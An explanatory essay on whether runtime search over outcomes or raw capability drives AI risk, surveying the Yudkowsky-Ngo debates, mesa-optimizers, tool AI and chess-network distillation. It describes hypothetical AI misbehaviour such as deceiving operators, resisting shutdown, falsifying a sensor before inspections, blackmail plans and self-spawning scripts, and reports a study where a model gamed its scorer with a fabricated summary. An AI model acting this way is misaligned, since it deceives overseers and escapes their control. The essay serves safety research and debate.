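# Is Runtime Search Over Outcomes What Makes Advanced AI Dangerous?

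## What runtime search is and what is claimed about it

A computer program uses runtime search when it decides what to do by generating several candidate actions or plans while it runs, evaluating them and picking one. Chess engines and satellite navigation both work this way. The search is consequentialist if the program scores each candidate by its predicted outcome rather than by the kind of action it is. The word "consequentialist" comes from moral philosophy, but here it describes only how the program chooses.

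AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI comes from runtime search. Some hold that a program searching over outcomes can find strategies nobody foresaw, such as deceiving its operators or gathering resources. Others hold that a system is dangerous because of what it can bring about, and that how it chooses its actions matters little.

### The four-step loop

A consequentialist search proposes candidates, predicts the outcome of each, scores the predicted outcomes, and chooses the candidate with the best score. DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post by members of the lab's safety team on how AI might cause a catastrophe, describes a system of this kind, which predicts where each plan would lead, measures the results by a common standard and picks the winner.

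Suppose a van must visit a bakery, a school and a clinic and then return to its depot. The drive from the depot takes 10 minutes to the bakery, 15 to the school and 20 to the clinic. Driving from the bakery takes 12 minutes to the school and 25 to the clinic, and driving from the school to the clinic takes 8. The clinic needs its parcel within 25 minutes of the van's departure. The dispatcher scores a route by its total driving minutes, adds 30 if that parcel is late, and wants the lowest score. The van can visit the three stops in six different orders.

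| Order of stops | Total minutes | Clinic reached at minute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, school, bakery | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| School, clinic, bakery | 58 | 23 | 58 |
| Clinic, bakery, school | 72 | 20 | 72 |
| Bakery, school, clinic | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Bakery, clinic, school | 58 | 35 | 88 |
| School, bakery, clinic | 72 | 52 | 102 |

The program sends the van to the clinic first, though nobody gave it a rule about clinics. It chooses this order based on the predicted arrival times and the penalty. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this kind of choice as doing one thing because a forecast links it to a preferred result.

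Listing every candidate soon becomes impractical, because even fifteen stops can be visited in about 1.3 trillion orders. Practical programs therefore use early predictions to choose which candidates to generate. Some work backwards. Arbital describes this method as starting from the desired outcome, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until the answer is an action available now.

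A system's world model is the part that predicts what follows from an action. In the van example, six driving times are enough for a world model. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned its own world model of chess, Go and other games and used it to plan moves.

### Acting without comparing

A driver who has done the same round for ten years goes to the clinic, the school and the bakery without considering any other order. She is following a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* likewise contrasts planning a trip from New York to San Francisco with pulling a hand off a hot stove. He adds that the distinction quickly blurs, because all complex thought is made up of many small steps that look like reflexes.

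A learned policy can look purposeful. Arbital gives the example of a program that has learned to play the video game Pong: it may have no forecast of what happens if the paddle moves, and may just repeat whatever won last time. The difference shows when circumstances change. If roadworks double the drive from school to clinic, the dispatcher enters the new figure and the search program ranks the routes afresh. The driver's habit persists until experience corrects it. (Engineers can also train a policy to copy a search program's choices, so the same behaviour may come from either source.)

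Many systems mix the two. In DeepMind's AlphaZero, a learned network estimates which moves are worth considering and how good a position is, and a search looks ahead along the promising lines. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a design that would switch between the two ways of acting. According to VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, a fast "Mode 1" links perception directly to action, and a slower "Mode 2" uses the world model. To plan, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, one module proposes sequences of actions, finds the one with the lowest estimated future cost, and outputs its first step.

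Training also involves search, but this is separate from search at runtime. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a learning algorithm searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well. The finished network may do no searching itself. If it does, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. This definition depends on the network's internal structure, not its behaviour. For example, the designer of a bottle cap compared alternatives, but the cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without doing any search.

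This makes some systems hard to classify. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero and MuZero as planners but leaves AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as an open question. He also notes that one could not tell directly from GPT-3's output whether the model planned while producing it. Newer language models write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer or action. Sometimes the model lists several options in that text, predicts how each would turn out and picks one, which is the four-step loop in words. At other times it works through a single calculation without comparing options.

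### Objectives and where they come from

The objective is the rule that scores predicted outcomes. For the van, it is driving minutes plus the lateness penalty. This is a proxy objective, meaning that it only approximates what the designer wants. The dispatcher also cares about road safety, which the score leaves out.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the choice as a formula:

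$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\,\hat{r}(o)$$

Here π is a candidate policy, ρ(o | π) is the probability that it leads to outcome o, and r̂ is the proxy objective. The agent ends up with the policy whose outcomes score best on average. In the van example, each route leads to one certain outcome, so the sum has a single term. The dispatcher's score is a penalty, so the program looks for the minimum. The formula specifies which policy is selected but not how it is found. A search at runtime could find it, and so could a long training process. A system's objective can therefore score outcomes even if the system doesn't search over outcomes while it runs.

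Marklund and colleagues contrast such objectives with ones that score the action itself. Imitation learning uses the second kind, training a system to do or write what a human would in the same situation. For example, a language model in its first stage of training learns to predict human text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that such a model pursues no goal, and that developers typically add goal-directedness later, when they tune it to follow instructions and earn approval from human raters.

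Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a well-scored result. The Pong program learned this way. Developers now train language models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the model when its answer passes.

A system engages in specification gaming, or reward hacking, when it scores well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of tasks that included summarising an article, but the file for that task was empty. The model read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format.

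Convergent instrumental goals are subgoals that help with most final goals. A program that runs deliveries and one that runs a laboratory have different aims, but more money and computing power would help both, and neither could pursue its aim after someone switched it off. Arbital lists resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers among the strategies that arise this way.

### The search claim and the capability claim

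The search claim is that consequentialist search at runtime is the main source of danger from advanced AI. It has three versions that differ in strength, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strong form of the claim is that there is no catastrophic risk without such search. On this view, a system that never compares predicted outcomes may still fail and do damage, but it will not permanently take control away from humanity. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) comes close to this claim (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI could found and run innovative companies for years. Either it searches for actions that fulfil desires about the future, or it imitates skilled humans. He expects ruthlessness by default from the first but not the second.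 However, he also thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism and dictatorship deserve attention, and he counts reinforcement learning as well as planning under "consequentialism", so part of what worries him happens in training.

The moderate form of the claim is that search is the largest of several contributors to the danger. The DeepMind team asked which story would be most likely if misaligned AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. They chose one in which a system reasons over outcomes toward a goal its designers did not intend, seeks power as a means to that goal, and uses deception to escape notice. The team was ranking the routes to catastrophe, not estimating how likely catastrophe is. Hubinger and colleagues also base their argument on search, because they expect a system that searches to pursue a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary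 nor sufficient for the danger.

The weak form of the claim is only that search makes a capable system more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes a similar position on agency, which it defines as steering consistently toward particular outcomes despite obstacles. In its account, agency becomes risky only in combination with other abilities, such as a system's awareness that it is being evaluated. The definition is based on observable behaviour, so it covers a policy that behaves purposefully as well as a planner.

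The capability claim, by contrast, holds that the danger comes from what a system can bring about, whatever process produces its actions. On this view, a policy that learned to mislead inspectors because doing so scored well in training would be as dangerous as a planner that worked out the same deception at runtime. Capability here means more than test results, because it includes both a system's skill and its means of acting on the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a model which only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with access to tools and infrastructure, though it may still have a large influence if people or software act on what it writes.

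The weak form and the capability claim can both be true. Search usually makes a system better at its tasks, and if that is the only way it adds danger, the two sides don't disagree. If a system did less harm with its search switched off, that would therefore settle little, because the system would probably also do less of everything else.

A better test would hold capability fixed. It would compare two systems that perform equally well across a wide range of tasks and have the same access to the world, one that searches and one that follows a learned policy. Both would face situations that neither met in training, where deception or grabbing resources would help them succeed, and the test would measure how often each system does these things and how much damage follows. If the capability claim is right, the results should be about the same. A large gap would favour the moderate form, but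 even a small one would show that search adds something beyond capability. A single catastrophe from a system that does not search would refute the strong form. In practice, it is hard to match two systems so closely, and harder still to be sure that the one following a learned policy is not also running a search inside its network.

Chess engines are the reverse case, with strong search but little capability. Neither camp is surprised that they pose no threat, since they model only the board. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between advanced capability, planning, and strategic awareness. He uses "strategic awareness" to mean having a world model good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, plans but lacks that awareness.

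### Why the answer matters

If the strong form is true, developers could make a very capable system safe from catastrophe by building it without consequentialist search, and inspectors could focus on checking for any remaining search. If the moderate form is true, removing search would eliminate the largest part of the risk, and other safeguards would have to address the rest. If the capability claim is true, limiting search would help only to the extent that it made the system less capable. Developers would have to restrict skill and access directly, and a system without search would need the same precautions as any other.

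Several safety proposals depend on whether runtime search is what makes advanced AI dangerous. Arbital discusses two designs meant to avoid choosing actions by their consequences: "oracles", which only answer questions, and agents that imitate a reference human. Bengio and colleagues consider removing goal-directedness from AI systems and limiting their means of acting. Such designs may only move the search elsewhere. People would ask an oracle for plans and carry them out, and one speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says the danger lies in the search for a powerful plan, whoever executes it. Arbital points out that an AI imitating a human who plans must represent that planning internally.

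Giving up search could also make AI less useful. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build planners, because running scientific experiments or selling a new product seems to require choosing actions by their likely results. On the related question of objectives, Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which is not possible with an objective that scores each action against human practice.

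## The argument that searching over outcomes produces dangerous plans

The case for the search claim is mostly about plans, and only secondarily about machines. Almost any sequence of actions fails to reach a difficult goal. Among the few that succeed, the argument goes, many would harm people, so a process that picks plans purely for their results will tend to pick a harmful one. The steps are these:

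1. A hard goal needs a rare plan, because almost every possible plan fails.
2. Search can find a rare plan by scoring predicted outcomes, whatever kind of plan it is.
3. The objective that does the scoring leaves out most of what people care about.
4. Many of the plans that reach a hard goal gain resources, deceive people or stop them from interfering.
5. So a strong enough search tends to return a plan of that sort.

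No single author states the argument in exactly this form. Much of it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who debated it with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. In a 6 November note on the transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any point in it as his main idea, because what he stressed depended on what the other person doubted. He also kept adding "by default". He thinks people could in principle build systems to which the argument doesn't apply, but he doubts they will learn how in time.

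### The outcome pump

The premise about the objective has the oldest illustration. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines an "outcome pump", a pocket device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the machine resets time unless that outcome occurs. It can also favour outcomes by degrees. If the chance of a reset is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1. As a formula:

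$$P'(o) \propto P(o)\,[1 - r(o)]$$

Here P(o) is the chance of outcome o without the pump, r(o) is the chance that the pump resets time after o, and P′(o) is the chance of o with the pump running. The pump only selects outcomes; it has no mind and considers no plans.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, because his objective scored her distance from the building but not whether she survived. The pump also has a regret button, and it resets nearly every future in which the user presses it. He gets a future in which a burning beam crushes him before he can. If he forbids explosions, his mother falls from a window and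 breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

A designer today could build a language model's judgement into the objective instead of settling for distance, because a model given a description of the explosion can identify it as something nobody would want. Yudkowsky added a note to the post in May 2024 saying that it concerns what an AI would have to value, and that he never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. The option of using a model's judgement still weakens the premise, because such an objective leaves out far less than distance does. However, a search might find outcomes that the model wrongly approves, and training might produce a system that pursues something other than the objective its designer wrote.

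People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about how serious these problems are. In his November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning is "a major scary thing". But he thought it was scary only when aimed at a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that AI systems would end up with good enough goals without much special effort.

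### Finding rare plans

The premises about rare plans and search rest on a comparison with following rules. On 5 September 2021 Ngo suggested that obedience might be as natural an aim for a mind as making paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rule book would need an unmanageable number of rules to match someone who observes, predicts and searches. Even a rule book for the delivery van would need an entry for every combination of roadworks and deadlines.

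However, training can produce a rule book of this kind without anyone listing the rules. Three days later, the two men discussed a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Many parts of its brain change slightly as a result, and on the next hunt it uses those changes with no obvious search at that moment. Yudkowsky still called the cat "a baby consequentialist" because it ends up with the mouse even when the surroundings vary.

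Yudkowsky's notion of search includes both the training that shapes a policy and any comparing the system does when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimizer more narrowly. The system itself must search, using an objective represented inside it, so a cat that ran entirely on stored adjustments would not qualify. An argument that works for Yudkowsky's broad notion does not by itself establish the search claim, which is about runtime. There may also be other ways to find rare plans, and Byrnes allows that imitating skilled humans is one.

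One remark does single out runtime search. On 5 September Yudkowsky said that the first artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level ability, would probably not look exactly like GPT-3, partly because an operator can run MuZero at a greater search depth but not GPT-3. He expected the fatal system to be one that gets more dangerous when someone lets its loops run longer on more chips.

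Developers can now also make a language model do more computation before it answers, by letting it write a longer chain of thought. A longer chain of thought is not always a deeper search over outcomes, but the contrast between MuZero and language models is less sharp than it was in 2021.

### Why effective plans might be harmful

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* illustrates the premise about resources and deception by retelling a conversation between the blogger Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. He argues that few plans happen to respect human values because those values take far more information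 to specify than goal-seeking does. He points out that this reasoning does not yet involve an agent.

Wentworth thinks the space of plans is so large that it is hard to find a harmless one that works. In his view, people who hope to ask an AI for 100 plans and throw out the bad ones expect about half to be reasonable. Raemon adds that the person reading the plans might not recognise a harmless one that works, and that training the AI to give reasonable-seeming plans might teach it to hide the harm.

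Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated the 2021 debate, and in notes dated 12 September he explains why effective plans would resist interference. He imagines a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time someone carries it out. Such a plan has to include ways to notice competitors, respond to them and recover from setbacks. He argues that this makes the plan alarming wherever it came from, because the same machinery could keep it on course toward any target. He compares it to a laser that refocuses itself in fog. Its operators want it to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to switch it off or redirect it, which Soares considers an unnatural thing to ask for.

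Wentworth asserts his proportions without counting, and nobody has a list of the plans to count. Mathematicians have tried to make such counts exact for idealised settings, with theorems on power-seeking. Gaining resources is also often harmless, as when a cancer laboratory buys reagents and hires technicians. Wentworth worries about plans that gain resources in ways that hurt people, and these rank highest only if the objective fails to penalise the harm. The premise about harmful plans therefore depends heavily on the premise about what the objective leaves out, so someone who expects objectives to improve has a reason to doubt both.

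### A tool that only prints plans

If the danger is in the plan, taking away a system's power to act should not help much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued the opposite in a May 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He suggested that a very capable AI could work the same way, scoring possibilities and showing the user its conclusions. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to Karnofsky's 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

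Google Maps runs a consequentialist search, since it compares routes by their predicted results. Karnofsky's proposed tool would also search, but it would then print what it found and stop, leaving people to decide whether to act.

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012, treating the tool as an oracle that answers questions about plans. Much of the wider discussion was about whether people could check the tool's output. A driver can see whether a route leads to the airport, but one commenter noted that people would follow a long plan for something important without really understanding it, and that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from plans like that. Yudkowsky made a related point in his reply, objecting that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. Even the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and its users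 would have struggled to explain a given prediction. Gwern adds that a question-answering system might steer its users toward easy questions, or toward changes that make the world easier to predict.

Ngo revived the proposal on 8 September 2021, describing a system that writes plans for humans to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a machine that sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose output a person retypes into an email. He also said that "it is the search itself that is dangerous when it's a strong enough search".

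Ngo then narrowed the proposal to a planner that solves hypothetical problems, about situations it is not in. Yudkowsky granted that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He warned that ordinary training might not produce such a planner, and that anyone could turn it into an ordinary planner by entering the real world as the hypothetical one. Ngo also asked whether training could lead a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that if a system was designing molecular machines, even 1% of its time spent on how to kill the operators would be lethal.

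Shah thought an AI would be somewhat safer if it only printed plans for people to carry out. He argued that a printed plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that those people didn't realise where it led, so the AI would have to be more intelligent before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world, and he considered an AI with weaker plans no more useful than a rock.

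His answer depends on his assumption that someone must use the AI for an act large enough to prevent everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. A company that wants a better battery doesn't need a plan on that scale, and its engineers may be able to check the plan they get. Printing plans therefore protects people less as the plans become harder to understand.

### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo raised a broader objection in a comment on the dialogue between Raemon and Wentworth. He kept the reasoning the same but replaced "cure cancer" with a range of tasks. The easier ones were winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The harder ones were founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer itself, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment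 problem and taking over the galaxy.

The argument clearly fails for chess. Chess programs find rare winning lines by search, but they don't gather resources or deceive anyone. Ngo thought the argument very likely failed for the poem too, and he guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it held for the galaxy. But the reasoning has the same structure in every version, so something outside the reasoning must distinguish the cancer case from chess, and the dialogue does not identify it.

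Ngo argued that a system with less agency than a person might beat people at cancer research, even if humans need a lot of agency to cure a disease. His reason was that humans are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is also why they lose to computers at chess. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky put the limit on what safe systems can do right between what most people can do and what Einstein could.

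Several readers replied that the safe tasks are isolated from the real world. One proposed that safety depends mostly on how easy and how isolated a task is. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, chess is easy and isolated, and founding a company is neither. Another said that chess programs are safe because their programmers can describe the whole space they search, whereas a person who had to win by any means would buy a copy of Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, instead of studying chess. A third imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle might advise asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, to hint that the player knows about his affair and will reveal it if the grandmaster wins.

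The blackmail plan and an ordinary chess move serve the same goal, but they come from different sets of candidates, and only a world model that includes the grandmaster's private life could predict that the blackmail would work. Every plan open to a chess engine is a series of moves, none of which gains money or misleads an operator. Isolation of this kind explains why the argument fails for chess and for machine-checked proofs. The argument needs the further premise that the search covers actions in a world with people in it and that the system can predict how those people will respond.

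Yudkowsky had already allowed for something like this on 5 September 2021, when he told Ngo that a "shallow mind" with a vast memory for proof patterns and a very deep search might prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He was not sure it would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He considered science a harder case because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and searches for experiments that will have particular effects. He placed analyzing data that the AI had not helped produce somewhere between mathematics and active science.

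The tasks in the middle of Ngo's list remain unsettled. He told the reader who had proposed isolation that the idea made sense, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty and contact with the world rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but had an intuition that a program might make a billion dollars by trading shares without being dangerous. To build a real product and beat established competitors, the commenter thought, a program would have to outwit people, and it could then easily realise that it could outwit humans in general.

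Other commenters argued that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer could not play chess safely, since it might drug its opponent or seize extra computers to check its moves. Ngo agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because a highly intelligent and agentic system would misbehave on almost any task. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence, in his view, about the first system able to do a particular task. He hoped that the first AI to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world.

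The replies about isolation only partly answer the objection. They give a condition that running a company meets and chess does not, but they give no way to tell whether an AI could cure cancer before it became dangerous. The argument can hold without an exact threshold, just as speed makes driving dangerous even if nobody can name the speed at which a crash becomes fatal. But the threshold matters a great deal in practice, because it determines how much useful work people can get from AI before it becomes dangerous.

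People disagree about the threshold partly because they picture progress differently. Shah expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen gradually until they amounted to consequentialist planning, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Soares expected such a change and called it a "phase shift".

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that a large amount of consequentialism is very dangerous, but he doubted whether that one abstraction explains enough about the years before such systems exist. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's early writing had stressed AI that improves itself, and that deep learning then produced powerful systems by another route. Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed this, but he did not think it made his arguments about self-improvement false, since a different way for AI to advance had simply come first. Ngo replied that the prediction of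 extinction depends on an unstated premise that nothing similar will happen again.

### Random plans and trained systems

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gives a version of the argument that doesn't involve a searching system. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language. The plan is known only to achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. If he is right, having humans carry out the steps would not help, because the steps themselves are harmful.

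One critic accepted the conclusion about the random plan but thought the reasoning was mostly circular. Many such plans would amount to running an unfamiliar program and following its output, and that program would be an extremely capable AI. The argument would then rely on the danger of AI, which it was supposed to explain. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation, since most of the plans would still kill people one way or another. The critic also argued that the short programs that achieve a given goal include many strange and hostile ones, and that they give poor intuitions about how AI will turn out in practice. This second objection is stronger, because no developer picks plans at random.

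The outcome pump's result depends heavily on where the candidate outcomes come from. Its formula multiplies the chance that an outcome would have happened without the pump by the chance that the pump keeps it. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter is 10,000 times as likely to bring the mother out as the gas main is to explode. If the pump favours the explosion by a factor of 100 because it throws her farther, the firefighter's rescue is still 100 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump favours the explosion by a factor of a million, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

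A language model trained on human writing likewise starts with the kinds of plans people write, few of which involve blowing up buildings. A light search among its suggestions will mostly return ordinary plans, but a heavier search can reach unusual ones. Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the starting point by making the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

On 8 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky why training should produce strong general searchers when other kinds of system could score just as well. Yudkowsky said that it depends on how hard the training optimizes. A difficult task contains many smaller problems, and he expects training to find one coherent way of solving them all before it finds a separate trick for each. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones too, whether or not anyone wanted that.

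This would explain how a skill learned on harmless tasks could carry over to harmful ones, but it does not show how often a trained system will propose a harmful plan. To apply the argument to a particular system, we would need to know how rare such plans are among its candidates and how strongly its search favours a higher score. Neither Wentworth's list nor Bensinger's random draw provides this information.

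## The reply that capability carries the risk, whatever produces it

Someone who thinks the risk comes from capability can accept most of that argument and still deny that runtime search is the source of the danger. A network can learn to make the choices a search would have made, and a harmful plan does the same damage whether a search or a learned policy produced it. A search with a readable objective may also be easier to supervise than a policy nobody can interpret.

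### Copying a search into a policy

AlphaZero copies its own search as a normal part of its training, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out in detail. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate v of the final result, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. Training repeats this cycle:

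1. The program simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions so far.
2. It counts how often it tried each first move and turns the counts into probabilities, written **π**.
3. It picks a move using **π**, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with result z.
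4. It adjusts the network to bring **p** closer to **π** and v closer to z.
5. It plays the next games with the adjusted network, so each new search starts from better suggestions.

The adjustment in the fourth step reduces this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search makes 60% of its tries on the middle move and 20% on each of the others. The second term is then about 1.18, and it falls to 0.95 if the network matches the search's probabilities. After enough of these corrections, the network gives the middle move the highest probability before any search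 begins.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the transformer rates every legal move and takes the best, without examining the opponent's replies.

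The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, however, the model's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games which programs play to the end, that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The model's only input is the current board, so it can't plan ahead to avoid a draw by repetition, and when several moves win, it may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. In such positions the researchers let Stockfish choose among the model's top moves,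 so the play was not entirely free of search.

Rating each legal move by its predicted chance of winning is also a consequentialist search in a small way, though it looks only one move ahead. A policy in the strict sense names a move without comparing outcomes. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, each contain a network that can do this. Ruoss and colleagues included these networks in a tournament, with the following ratings:

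| Program | Network names a move | Network rates outcomes | With look-ahead search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind transformer | not entered | 2299 | not entered |

Leela's policy network alone played about as well as the transformer. Adding search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, a lead that means winning about 96% of the available points. A network trained to copy a search can therefore be very strong and still much weaker than the search itself. Better network design may narrow the gap. The Leela team's report, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), points out that the DeepMind group was trying to distil a search algorithm into a network rather than to build the strongest player.

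Strong play by a network with no search program attached does not prove that no search is taking place, because the network might look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers improved play up to about 16 layers, and they note that a transformer may learn to perform successive steps of a search in successive layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Jenner and colleagues that reported evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network.

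The copy includes the bad choices, which matters for safety. If a search program running a factory finds that falsifying a sensor reading before each inspection raises its score, a network trained on the program's choices would falsify the reading too, without ever evaluating the option of an honest one. The inspectors would be just as misled, and a check for planning software would find none.

A defender of the search claim can reply that a search had to discover the trick first. This is true here and suggests that developers should examine a search's choices before training a network on them. Ruoss and colleagues also expect that a network trained on another program's answers is unlikely to do much better than that program. AlphaZero avoids this limit because each improved network makes the next search stronger. But the reply concerns search during training, and switching off that search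 no longer prevents the harm once the network is running.

### The work and the engine

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, goes further by describing a catastrophe that begins with a system nobody designed to search or to want anything. The system is a language model with better intuition than any human, but it has no memory between runs, and in each run it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its developer has read the arguments about dangerous AI and believes these limits make it safe.

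The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code the model returns. The developer reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it.

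The essay then considers other possible outcomes. The script might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. In the worst case, one run of the model detects that the others are badly coordinated and writes code to keep track of the remaining time. Another run rebuilds the parent script so that later runs can improve it. The programs spread across the local computers, and one branch, which has started storing its results in a database, shuts the others down. The model has not changed, but a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips has formed around it.

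According to the essay, the model wrote the script because it was a good answer and training had made the model good at answering, so it needed no hidden motive. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could recommend calling a different model. Even if it only advised a paperclip factory, it might help invent self-replicating machines that someone could later misuse. The essay compares this with human history, in which people came close to nuclear war and engineered viruses mostly by pursuing other aims.

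The author contrasts this view with Yudkowsky's, in which search is central. In the essay, search appears in the training that produced the model and in the programs that the model sets off, but not in the model itself. This is a good objection to the hope that a developer can stay safe by building a model without search, but a weaker one to the claim that search causes the catastrophe, because the disaster starts only after the script begins generating, trying and selecting plans. The author concedes that agents, systems that act in pursuit of a goal, will almost always be the means by which AI destroys humanity. The story also depends on a model that writes nearly faultless code for a computer it has never seen, and on a person willing to run it.

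Yudkowsky himself has emphasized results. A commenter on the transcript of his 2021 debate with Ngo distinguished outcome pumps from consequentialists. By the commenter's definitions, an outcome pump is anything that reliably steers the world to a particular result, like the device in Yudkowsky's story about the burning building, and a consequentialist does this by selecting actions for their expected consequences. The commenter thought MIRI was claiming that every outcome pump must be a consequentialist, and suggested fires and black holes as possible exceptions.

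Yudkowsky replied that readers should at first forget about consequentialists and think about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines", he wrote, using "work" in the physicist's sense. He added that people often answer him with a case where some human did the same kind of work harmlessly. In that case, he said, one does have to study the human engine and its circumstances, because other outcome pumps won't share them. The commenter suspected that physicists had done the opposite and arrived at the idea of work by thinking about actual engines.

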